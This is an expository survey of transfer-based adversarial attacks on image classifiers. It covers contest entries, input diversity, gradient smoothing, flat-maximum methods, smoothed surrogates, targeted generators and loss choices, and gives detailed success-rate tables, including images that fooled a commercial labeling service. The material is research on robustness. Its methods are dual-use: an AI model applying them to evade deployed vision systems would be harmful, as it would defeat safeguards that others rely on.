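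The team then switched to a trained attack network like iwiwi's, generated perturbations for a limit of 16 and doubled them. On the 1,000 development images, the momentum attack fooled NASNet, a network outside its ensemble, 92.9 percent of the time, and the first- and second-placed defences of 2017 about 70 and 72 percent of the time. The trained network fooled each of the three on at least 99.9 percent of the images. The team's own defence exploited the peculiar errors that the attack caused. When a classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", the defence used the second answer instead, which raised its accuracy against the attack from 23.8 to 42 percent.

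*CAAD 2018* (Dong, Zhang and Yu, 2018), another paper from the contest, compared a trained network with the momentum attack, using only Inception v3 as a surrogate and an ε of 16 for both. Both fooled Inception v3 on at least 97 percent of the images. On seven unseen networks, the momentum attack's average success rate was 31 percent and the trained network's was 90 percent. Training on many images may prevent the attack from fitting any one of them too closely, though the trained network also used a different loss and had random noise added to its training images.

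The trained attack was more fragile when the researchers enlarged, shrank and restored the images before classifying them. Its success rate on Inception-ResNet v2 fell from 93 to 34 percent, while the momentum attack's fell from 38 to 25 percent. The paper reports second and third place in the untargeted track, but GeekPwn (2018) gives those places to the teams Labmem2018 and TSAIL.

In the targeted track, Sharma's team had no trained attack network and went back to using momentum. It first ignored the time limit to see whether more iterations would make the attack transfer. The next table shows the share of development images that each network or defence classified as the target class, with ε = 32. The "randomized" attack resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient, as the second-placed 2017 defence does before classifying.

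| Attack | Iterations | Inception v3 (surrogate) | NASNet (unseen) | First-placed 2017 defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 99.7% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100% | 0.52% | 0% |
| Momentum, randomized | 10 | 73.5% | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Momentum, randomized | 100 | 97.4% | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| Momentum, randomized | 500 | 100% | 50.3% | 43.8% |
| Momentum, randomized | 1,000 | 100% | 71.5% | 68.9% |

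Running the ordinary momentum attack for a hundred times as many iterations raised its transfer rate only from about one image in 1,000 to five in 1,000. With random resizing, the extra iterations improved transfer greatly, and it kept rising even after 500 iterations, when success on Inception v3 had already reached 100 percent. The 2017 winners were therefore right that more time would not have made their own attack transfer, but it would have made a slightly different attack transfer, at a perturbation limit twice the highest in their contest.

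The 2017 defence removes noise from an image before classifying it. Two of its four classifiers were in the winning team's 2017 ensembles, so the zeros for this defence also show that attacking the right networks didn't help once the image had been changed.

The time limit allowed Sharma's team only ten iterations, too few for random resizing to work by itself, so the team blurred each gradient before using it. After ten iterations with blurring, NASNet classified 29.6 percent of the images as the target class, and 45.9 percent when the attack also resized the images at random. The final entry blurred every gradient but resized the image in only half the iterations to protect white-box success. It attacked five adversarially trained networks, which required 50 gradient evaluations per image. In 2017, toshi-k had also smoothed gradients and found that this did not reduce success in the untargeted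 track but sometimes did in the targeted one.

FatFingers' switch also appears in *CAAD 2018* (Liu, Zhang and Yu, 2018), a short paper on the fifth-placed targeted entry. The entry uses the same update with six surrogate models, four ordinarily trained and two adversarially trained.

### The comparison nobody ran

Neither contest shows whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more models or more iterations, because no entry varied K and T while holding total computation constant. The 2017 winners used two different splits between models and iterations, but they used the eight-model split only for their non-targeted attack and the other only for their targeted attack. toshi-k scored 0.756 with 45 evaluations and the winners scored 0.782 with 80, but the winners also used momentum and different surrogates. Sharma's team chose to reduce iterations rather than models based on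 judgment, without testing the alternative.

Contest scores would not have clearly shown whether extra models or extra iterations improve transfer more. Adding a network to the ensemble can raise the score because the image transfers better or because some defenders happened to download that same network. A clean test would compare, say, eight models for ten iterations, four for 20 and two for 40, with the same images and attack, and measure success only on networks that none of the ensembles contain. Both toshi-k and Liu, Zhang and Yu remark that adding models or iterations would easily make their attacks stronger, but they don't say which would help more.

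## 2018 to 2025: averaging and smoothing gradients to reduce overfitting

People who train networks on too few pictures often use data augmentation, which means flipping, cropping or resizing the pictures so that the network can't just memorize them. An attacker with one surrogate can do the same, because a network given a resized picture behaves a little like a different network given the original. Sangxia Huang had already used noise and changes of perspective in a similar way in the 2017 contest. From 2018 on, researchers developed the idea into a family of methods. Some add no gradient evaluations, and others multiply the computation an attack needs by 20 or more.

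### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues left I-FGSM as it was, except that their attack may alter the picture before it computes each gradient. One iteration goes like this:

1. With probability p, usually 0.5, the attack alters the picture. Otherwise it skips to step 4.
2. It enlarges the picture from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 329.
3. It adds a black border of random width on each side, to make a picture 330 pixels square.
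4. It computes the surrogate's loss on the result and carries the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels.
5. It takes the usual step and clips.

The method, called input diversity, uses only one version of the image in each iteration, so it needs the same number of gradient evaluations as I-FGSM. The table gives its success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate, ε = 15 and about 18 iterations for the iterative attacks.

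| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Random resizing more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer to the two ordinary networks without reducing white-box success on the surrogate. With three other surrogates, white-box success fell by at most 2.3 points. Resizing and momentum together gained 49 points on Inception v4, somewhat more than the sum of their separate gains of 21 and 22 points. One reason may be that momentum adds up gradients from many differently altered copies of the image, so the combined attack averages over these copies while processing only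 one per iteration.

The trade-off between white-box success and transferability is clearer in attacks on several surrogates. The team attacked six networks and tested the images on a seventh, holding out each of the seven in turn. On average, input diversity lowered I-FGSM's white-box success from 96.7 to 90.9 percent and raised its transfer rate from 25.1 to 50.8 percent. When the attack altered the images more often, they transferred better but fooled the surrogates less often, as one would expect if the alterations prevent overfitting.

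With a step size of 1, increasing the iterations from 15 to 31 also raised both the white-box and transfer success rates for I-FGSM with input diversity. But 15 steps of 1 reach the perturbation limit of 15 only if they all go in the same direction, so the longer attacks could also make up for steps that reversed direction. When the team shrank the steps as it added iterations, the transfer rate hardly changed. The gain may therefore have come more from the extra distance than from the extra gradients.

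Xie and colleagues then reran the winning untargeted entry of the 2017 contest, with the same eight surrogates and ten iterations, against six defences. Adding input diversity raised its average success rate from 66.4 to 73.0 percent. This average understates the gain in transfer because three of the six defences were among the surrogates, and success on those fell from about 97 to 94.5 percent. Success on the other three, the contest's leading defences, rose from about 36 to 51 percent. The largest gain was against the defence that, like input diversity, resizes and pads images at random.

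### Shifts, brightness and nearby points

Other methods average over different changes to the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe the main ones.

The translation-invariant method, TIM, approximates the average gradient over copies of an image shifted by a few pixels. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, computing that average directly would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients. TIM instead assumes that the network's gradient stays about the same under such small shifts, so it computes one gradient and averages shifted versions of it, with weights that shrink with distance. This amounts to blurring the gradient, as Sharma's team did in the 2018 contest to save time.

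The scale-invariant method (SIM), from Lin's team, uses five copies of the image and computes a separate gradient for each. "Scale" refers to the brightness of the copies rather than their size. Admix, a related method, also blends a little of a picture from another class into the image.

Variance tuning averages over random points near the current image. In iteration t it computes

vₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓJ(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)

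where r₁ to r_N are random offsets. This is the difference between the average gradient in the neighbourhood and the gradient at the image itself. In the next iteration, the attack adds vₜ to the new gradient before it updates the momentum sum. If the difference changes slowly, the result is close to the average gradient around the new image.

| Method | What it averages in one iteration | Gradient evaluations per iteration, one surrogate |
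|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | Nothing (one random version of the picture) | 1 |
| Translation (TIM) | Shifted versions of a single gradient | 1 |
| Scale (SIM) | Gradients at five levels of brightness | 5 |
| Variance tuning | Gradients at N nearby points, as a correction | N + 1 |

In *LRS*, Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) compared several of these methods with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 8 and 50 iterations. Every method fooled the surrogate on every image. Over ten unseen networks, the average transfer rate was 27.7 percent for a plain iterative attack, 34.0 for TIM, 41.7 for SIM and 42.4 for Admix. TIM gained its six points without extra gradient evaluations. SIM gained 14 points but, with the usual five copies, took 250 gradient evaluations per image instead of 50. Admix, which also blends in other pictures, scored less than a point higher than SIM.

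### Gradient alignment

The training analogy suggests that averaging should help, but not what it should improve. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) worked this out for small perturbations.

Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient at the original picture and g for the unseen model's. Suppose the limit ε applies to the overall length of the perturbation. To first order, the best attack on the surrogate moves a distance ε along ĝ, and the unseen model's loss then rises by

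Δ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the unseen model would move along g and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖, which is why the cosine gives the share that carries over. The length of the surrogate's gradient drops out entirely, but the length of the unseen model's gradient matters a great deal, since a model whose loss changes steeply is easier to damage from any direction.

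With the usual limit on each pixel value, the attack follows signs, and the rise is

Δ = ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ

Here the fraction of the damage that carries over depends on how often the signs agree, with each entry weighted by its absolute value in g. If the signs agree on entries that make up 55 percent of g's total absolute value, the damage to the unseen model is 55 − 45 = 10 percent of the white-box damage.

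A simple invented example shows how averaging gradients over altered copies of a picture could raise the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and an unseen network's. Suppose each network's gradient has a part of length 1 that all networks share and a part of length 5 that is its own and perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between two networks' gradients is then 1/26, or about 0.04, at the upper end of what Liu's team measured on ImageNet networks in 2016. Suppose also that altering the picture leaves the shared part alone and completely randomizes the surrogate's own part. Averaging over 5 copies raises the cosine to 0.08, 20 copies to 0.13 and 100 copies to 0.18. The first few copies help far more than later ones, and the cosine can never exceed 0.20, because the unseen network's gradient still has its own part. Real copies should do worse, because they all pass through the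 same surrogate, and averaging can't remove the peculiarities of its gradient that persist under every alteration.

Alignment on the original picture is only the beginning for an attack that takes many steps. Demontis and colleagues also considered how much the surrogate's loss surface depends on the particular examples it was trained on. They defined the variability at an attack point as

V = E[J²] − (E[J])²

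that is, the variance of the loss over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If V is large, retraining the surrogate moves its peaks. A peak that moves when only the training sample changes is unlikely to sit in the same place on another model.

A surrogate's complexity is its capacity to fit its training data closely. A more complex version of the same type of model usually has a more variable loss surface. The team trained pairs of models, a simpler one that was tightly constrained and a more complex one that was less so, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s and to detect Android malware. The simpler models were better surrogates on average. For the digits, this held even when they had only a fifth of the training data. Simpler models were also harder to fool when attacked, because their gradients were smaller. An attacker would therefore prefer a simple surrogate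 and a complex victim.

These were two-class problems and small models, and the team warns against comparing complexity between different types of model. A shallow ImageNet network isn't necessarily a better surrogate than a deep one. The benefit of a smooth, stable loss surface more plausibly carries over. An attacker can look for smooth places on the surrogate's loss surface or smooth the surrogate itself.

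### Flat maxima

If the unseen model's loss surface looks like the surrogate's but is shifted slightly, an image at the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate may be well down the slope on the unseen model. For example, a narrow peak could have a loss of 4 − 3u² and a flat one 3 − 0.5u², where u is the distance from the top. On the surrogate, the narrow peak is better for the attack, with a loss of 4 against 3. If the unseen model's surface is shifted by one unit, the image from the narrow peak has a loss of 1 there, and the image from the flat peak has a loss of 2.5.

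This is the flat-maximum hypothesis, and it has a counterpart in training, where researchers have long suspected that networks generalize better if small changes to their weights hardly affect the loss. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two measures of flatness around an adversarial image x′, within a radius ξ (xi):

- zeroth-order: the largest drop in loss from x′ to any point within the radius
- first-order: ξ times the length of the longest gradient within the radius

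Before each update, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for the nearby point where the attack is weakest, then raises the loss there. Penalizing gradient norm (PGN) looks for points where the gradient is small.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both measures of flatness can be misleading. A search for small loss differences may end on a bump that looks flat only close up if the radius is too small, and a search for short gradients may end on a small plateau with steep ground nearby. They call this "deceptive flatness", and their attack combines the two measures.

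Applied exactly, the definitions nearly rule out the second failure. The loss can't drop by more than the distance travelled times the steepest gradient on the way, so if both definitions measure distance the same way, a point that is flat by the first-order measure is also flat by the zeroth-order one. The failure must therefore come from the attacks, which check gradients at only a few sampled points in a space with a quarter of a million dimensions and can easily miss points where the gradient is steep.

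The combined attack transferred better than PGN at ε = 16 with ten iterations. Its adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 95.2 percent of images, compared with 90.5 percent for PGN, and the transformer ViT on 56.7 percent, compared with 50.7 percent. With examples made on ResNet-50, the gain on ViT was only one percentage point, from 47.7 to 48.7 percent.

It is doubtful that flatness produced these gains. For each of 20 sampled points per iteration, the attack computes four gradients, g₀ to g₃, at slightly different places, and adds up

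g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + λ · [0.5 · (g₁ − g₀) + 0.5 · (g₃ − g₂)]

The part in square brackets is the flatness term. The team first tried g₀ and the flatness term alone, then added the other three gradients because the total tended to turn the wrong way after about seven iterations. Transfer improved considerably. But at the published settings, λ is about 0.003, so the flatness term changes the weights of the four gradients by less than 0.2 percent, leaving almost exactly a plain average over 80 nearby points. This takes 800 gradient evaluations per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

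The number of evaluations alone doesn't explain the ranking either. At the settings in the same comparison, RAP needs about 3,400 evaluations per image, but it fooled Inception v4 80.6 percent of the time and ViT 23.7 percent. Where an attack samples its gradients clearly matters, but it is less certain whether the best places work because they are flat.

### Smoothing the surrogate instead

An attacker can also smooth the gradients before the attack starts, most easily by stopping the surrogate's training early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They saved each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and attacked the saved versions. In a test between two ResNets, the best surrogates came from epochs 20 to 40, while the fully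 trained versions came from epochs 80 to 89.

With a ResNet-18 surrogate and ε of about 13, the unseen GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack was as follows. Lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 35.4% | 5.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.6% | 5.6% |

Momentum added nine points on the fully trained network and none on the partly trained one. This supports the view that momentum compensates for a rough loss surface, since the partly trained network apparently had little roughness to compensate for. Across training, momentum's advantage rose and fell with the measured curvature of the surrogate's loss (average correlation 0.86).

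Gradient alignment also explains only part of the result. Alignment with the unseen networks jumped after epoch 30 and in many cases stayed high, while transfer got worse again with further training. Curvature was lowest around the best epochs and then rose. A regression on alignment and curvature accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy under attack.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, undertraining lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 30.7 to 18.2 percent. It made almost no difference with MobileNetV2, a compact network whose curvature never had the same dip, and it didn't help with adversarially trained surrogates.

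Wu and colleagues smooth a finished network by training it a little more with a different objective. A function's local Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, within some neighbourhood. To make it small, they add a penalty to the training loss:

J(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖²

A second version penalizes curvature instead of slope, and a third uses both penalties. Computing the penalties exactly would take too long, so training approximates them by comparing the loss, or its gradient, at the image and at a nearby point.

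Ten epochs of this training raised the plain iterative attack's average transfer rate from 27.7 percent to 64.5 percent with the slope penalty, 67.6 percent with the curvature penalty and 69.9 percent with both. Admix reached only 42.4 percent on the ordinary surrogate. White-box success remained at 100 percent, and ResNet-50's estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 977 to 50. The smoothed network was also more robust, which agrees with the finding by Springer's team on slightly robust surrogates.

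Averaging still improves transfer when the surrogate is smoothed. On CIFAR-10, Admix raised the plain attack's transfer rate by about 11 points with either the ordinary or the smoothed surrogate.

All the extra computation for smoothing the surrogate comes before the attack. If the ten epochs cover ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and each image takes roughly three gradient evaluations, the preparation takes about 36 million evaluations. Attacking 5,000 images for 50 iterations each takes another 250,000. Averaging over 20 copies at each iteration on the ordinary surrogate would take five million, so smoothing requires more computation for a batch of that size. It requires less above about 38,000 images, and the savings grow with the number of images. Undertraining saves computation for an attacker who would have trained a surrogate anyway, but adds it for one who could have downloaded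 a trained network.

### Comparing methods at equal N

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should use the same number of altered copies of each picture when comparing picture-altering attacks, because 20 copies take 20 times as many gradient evaluations as one.

Their own method, BSS, cuts the picture into three strips at random places and stretches some while shrinking others, so that the total size stays the same. It does this in both directions. They compared it with four others:

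- BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture.
- SIA applies a separate random change to each block.
- DeCoWA warps the picture smoothly.
- OPS combines several kinds of change with random noise.

All five used momentum, ten iterations, ε = 16 and 21 copies per iteration, for a total of 210 evaluations per image. The table gives average transfer rates over ten unseen networks, five of which are transformers.

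| Method | Inception v3 as surrogate | DenseNet-121 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| DeCoWA | 69.2% | 80.0% |
| OPS | 68.5% | 84.7% |
| SIA | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| BSS | 84.1% | 90.5% |

BSS came first with both surrogates, though the team had tuned its settings on largely the same unseen networks. OPS's rank depended on the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SIA beat OPS on all ten unseen networks, but with DenseNet-121, OPS beat SIA on five, lost on four, and tied on one.

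The order also depends on the N used in the comparison. In a later version of the work, Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with 10 to 101 copies. The table shows transfer to ResNet-101, a close relative of the surrogate, and to CaiT, a transformer.

| Copies | ResNet-101, SIA | ResNet-101, OPS | CaiT, SIA | CaiT, OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.5% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| 21 | 87.1% | 84.6% | 59.8% | 67.4% |
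| 37 | 90.5% | 89.5% | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| 101 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 66.2% | 82.6% |

As the number of copies N increases, OPS goes from behind SIA to ahead of it on ResNet-101, and from level with it to 16 points ahead on CaiT. SIA gains little after the first 20 or so copies, which would make sense if its changes soon stop providing new information about the surrogate. OPS uses a wider range of changes and keeps improving for longer. Comparing methods at the same N is therefore fairer than not fixing N at all, but a small N favours methods that gain most from the first copies.

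A better transformation can help more than many additional copies. The later version adds simulated changes of viewing angle to the stretching. With ten copies, it fooled CaiT 73.5 percent of the time, a higher rate than SIA reached with 101.

Running time also differs between methods at the same N. At 101 copies, SIA took 2.1 seconds per image, OPS 9.5 and DeCoWA 24. Much of the difference comes from the software, because the released versions of OPS and DeCoWA process their copies largely one after another and use less than half as much memory as SIA.

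## 2021 to 2023: targeted attacks given hundreds of iterations

Researchers developed most averaging and smoothing methods for untargeted attacks. In 2020, they commonly believed that adjusting a single image could rarely make an unseen network output a chosen label. The best targeted results came from attacks that first trained extra networks for each target class. For example, the feature distribution attack (FDA) trains a small classifier for every target class at each surrogate layer it uses.

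### One generator per target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, went further and trained a whole generator for each target class. They argued that iterative attacks rely on the boundaries one surrogate draws between classes, which differ from network to network, as Liu's team had found in 2016. Their generator learns from real pictures of the target class instead. One training step goes like this:

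1. Take a batch of ordinary pictures and make a rotated, cropped, flipped or recolored copy of each.
2. Let the generator alter the pictures and the copies, then blur the result and clip it to the perturbation limit.
3. Run the altered pictures, along with real pictures of the target class, through the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Compare the surrogate's outputs for the two groups and update the generator's weights to make them more alike.

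The main part of the loss is D(P′‖Q) + D(Q‖P′). Here P′ is the surrogate's output distribution for altered images, Q is its output distribution for real images of the target class, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A further term compares the similarities among the altered images with those among the real images.

With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ε = 16, ResNet-50 classified 47.1 percent of the generator's adversarial images as the target class, averaged over ten target classes. The best earlier generator reached 17.1 percent, and FDA reached 5.4 percent. In a larger test with the same two networks, the generator reached 45.9 percent, a momentum attack 0.7 percent, and an attack with input diversity 2.1 percent.

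The generator trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 ordinary pictures, plus 1,300 pictures of the target class. Counting the altered copies, training takes about two million gradient evaluations on the surrogate, plus the computation to run the generator itself. Each generator covers one surrogate and one target class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about two billion evaluations. Once trained, a generator needs only one forward pass per picture.

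### Attacks that stopped too early

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) argued that the simple attacks had failed largely because researchers stopped them too soon. Most studies had run them for 20 iterations or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks.

The team used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 contest, with the target classes the organizers had assigned. The limit was ε = 16 and the step size was 2. The attack combined momentum, input diversity (random resizing and padding) and the blurred gradients of TIM, and ran for 300 iterations. With one surrogate, this required 300 gradient evaluations per image and took about three seconds on an Nvidia P100. A May 2021 draft by Zhao and colleagues reports about one second for 100 iterations. The 2018 contest allowed one second per image on the same type of processor, enough for nearly 100 iterations with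 a single surrogate.

Untargeted attacks converged quickly, while targeted attacks kept improving far beyond 20 iterations. But extra iterations alone weren't enough. With only momentum or only blurred gradients, targeted transfer stayed about as poor as before. Input diversity alone raised it substantially, and combining all three methods worked best. Sharma's team had found the same in the 2018 contest.

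Random resizing may explain why targeted attacks can use so many iterations. Over 300 iterations, the surrogate processes up to 300 versions of the image, so the extra iterations partly replace the extra copies used in other attacks.

Zhao's team also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, J = −z_t, where z_t is the surrogate's logit for the target class. Minimizing this loss maximizes that logit. Both losses produced the target class on the surrogate practically every time, so they couldn't be compared by white-box success. On the unseen network, the logit loss gave the target class a much higher confidence and rank than cross-entropy did.

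*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) repeated these tests with the same images and settings and averaged five runs. The table shows the share of images that the unseen network classified as the target class after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Cross-entropy, 20 | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit, 20 | Logit, 100 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 27.0% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
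| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.4% | 29.1% | 23.8% | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 12.3% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 38.6% | 43.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 8.6% | 10.9% | 13.7% | 33.8% | 37.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
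| VGG-16 | Inception v3 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Inception v3 | VGG-16 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, using the logit loss and 300 iterations raised the success rate from 27.0 percent to 71.8 percent. Four of the twelve surrogate-target pairs never exceeded 3 percent: all three with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and VGG-16 to Inception v3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNets and DenseNets are better surrogates because of their skip connections, which pass a signal around some of the layers.

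The attacks that used Inception v3 as the surrogate may also have ended before their transfer success rates levelled off. With the logit loss, these rates rose by more than half between 100 and 300 iterations, but only by about one percentage point. By contrast, the rate from VGG-16 to Inception v3 had nearly stopped rising.

Targeted attacks also transfer more often when the target class is more plausible for the clean image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the logit loss, Weng's team made DenseNet-121 predict the target class 83.7 percent of the time when that class ranked second for the clean image, and 52.4 percent when it ranked last. The assigned targets in the table fall between these extremes.

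### Several surrogates, and generators again

Zhao and colleagues next attacked several networks together. In the easier test, they held out each of six networks in turn, three from the Inception family and three ResNets, so the surrogates always included models from the same family as the held-out one. After 20 iterations, the average success rate was 51.6 percent with cross-entropy and 57.8 percent with the logit loss. After 100, the two losses performed almost equally, at 87.7 and 88.1 percent.

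Even the 20-iteration result was far better than the 11 to 18 percent that Dong's team obtained in 2017 with the same number of iterations and a looser perturbation limit. Half of Dong's surrogates were adversarially trained, which may have hurt the team's results. The newer attack also used random resizing and blurred gradients, so some of the improvement probably did not come from extra computation.

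The harder test used three of the four networks in the table as surrogates and the fourth as the unseen model. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy, both losses did better than with one surrogate, and Inception v3 remained the hardest to fool.

The team also compared the logit attack with Naseer's generators on the same ten target classes. The surrogate was either ResNet-50 alone or an ensemble of four ResNets.

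| Limit | Surrogates | Unseen model | Generator | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| ε = 16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| ε = 16 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| ε = 16 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| ε = 8 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| ε = 8 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| ε = 8 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
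| ε = 8 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate, the generator was slightly better at ε = 16, and the logit attack was as good or better at ε = 8. With four surrogates, the logit attack did better in every case. Zhao's team suspects that the generator produces large patterns typical of the target class, which are less effective when the perturbation limit is small.

Whether an iterative attack or a trained generator uses less computation depends on the number of pictures. If training the generator takes two million evaluations, the same computation would cover about 6,700 pictures with an iterative attack that uses 300 evaluations per picture. An attacker with fewer pictures for a given target class uses less computation with the iterative attack, while one with many more can save computation by training a generator.

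The comparison leaves out VGG surrogates, where the generator had looked most impressive. Naseer's generator reached 47 percent from VGG-19 to ResNet-50, whereas the logit attack reached 11.6 percent from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. The two tests used VGG networks of different depths and different target classes. However, the logit attack did only slightly better on Naseer's ten classes than on the contest's targets when both tests used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so the classes probably explain little of the gap. Training on thousands of pictures seems to make better use of a poor surrogate than running 300 iterations on one picture.

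Zhao and colleagues also submitted 100 images, computed on all four networks, to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service that returned up to ten labels per image. The target class, or one close in meaning, appeared anywhere among those labels for 18 percent of the images made with the logit loss and 7 percent of those made with cross-entropy. The service left out the correct label for 51 percent of the images in each group.

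### The shrinking gradient

The usual explanation for the logit loss's advantage starts from a short derivation. If p_t is the probability of the target class, the cross-entropy loss is

J = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_j)

and its derivative with respect to the target logit is

∂J/∂z_t = p_t − 1

Let p_t be the probability the surrogate assigns to the target class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is −0.5 when p_t is 0.5, −0.01 when p_t is 0.99 and −0.0001 when p_t is 0.9999. The push toward the target class therefore weakens as the surrogate becomes more confident in that class. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy makes the attack stall, while the logit loss lets it keep improving.

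The derivation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because these attacks step by the sign of the gradient. A gradient of 0.0001 moves a pixel value as far as a gradient of 1. The momentum formula in the same paper also divides each new gradient by its size before adding it to the sum, so a late gradient counts as much as an early one. In an attack that follows these formulas, smaller gradients alone don't change the result, at least until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately.

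Weng and colleagues support this with an experiment in which they divided all the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before computing cross-entropy. With a large T, the gradient points in almost the same direction as the logit loss's gradient but is 1/T as long. Shrinking the gradient a hundredfold made almost no difference to the attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which succeeded 72.3 percent of the time at T = 100 and 71.8 percent of the time with the logit loss.

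Shrinking gradients can matter if the attack adds them up without first dividing them by their size, as the algorithm in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does. A gradient computed at p_t = 0.5 could then outweigh thousands computed at p_t = 0.9999, and the attack would keep repeating its early direction whatever the new gradients were. *Back in Black* (2021) describes a similar diagnosis by Li and colleagues (2020), that shrinking gradients let the accumulated momentum dominate. Li's team proposed a loss called Po+Trip, whose gradient grows as the attack approaches the target class. It beat cross-entropy after 20 iterations in the easier ensemble test but was behind after 100. Zhao's team blames steps that became too large, but the length of a sign step is fixed.

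The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. The logit loss depends only on the target's logit, while cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the other classes, because its derivative with respect to the logit of each other class i is p_i. However small the whole gradient gets, nearly all of the weight on these other classes goes to those with the highest logits. A class whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight.

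A third loss helps separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its direction. The loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* raises the target's logit and lowers the strongest rival's, both with a constant derivative, until the gap reaches a chosen value. Without this cutoff, its gradient need not shrink. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that attacks using it transferred much worse than those using the logit loss, with or without the cutoff. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit. That would also explain part of cross-entropy's disadvantage, independently of vanishing gradients.

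Weng's team offers another explanation based on the margin, the target's logit minus that of another class. Under cross-entropy, the margin rises fast in the first few iterations and then levels off at around 10, after which the logits of the target and the other classes fall together. A wider margin on the surrogate lets the attack tolerate larger differences in an unseen network's scores. In the pug example from the 2016 section, raising "sea lion" by 40 instead of 20 would halve the share of the effect that must transfer.

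Dividing the logits by T delays the leveling off, because the original margin must be T times as large to produce the same probability. It also spreads the gradient over more rival classes. At T = 5, a rival whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets only 2.7 times the weight. The table shows the success rate after 300 iterations at each temperature, with DenseNet-121 as the unseen model.

| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 |
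|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (ordinary) | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |

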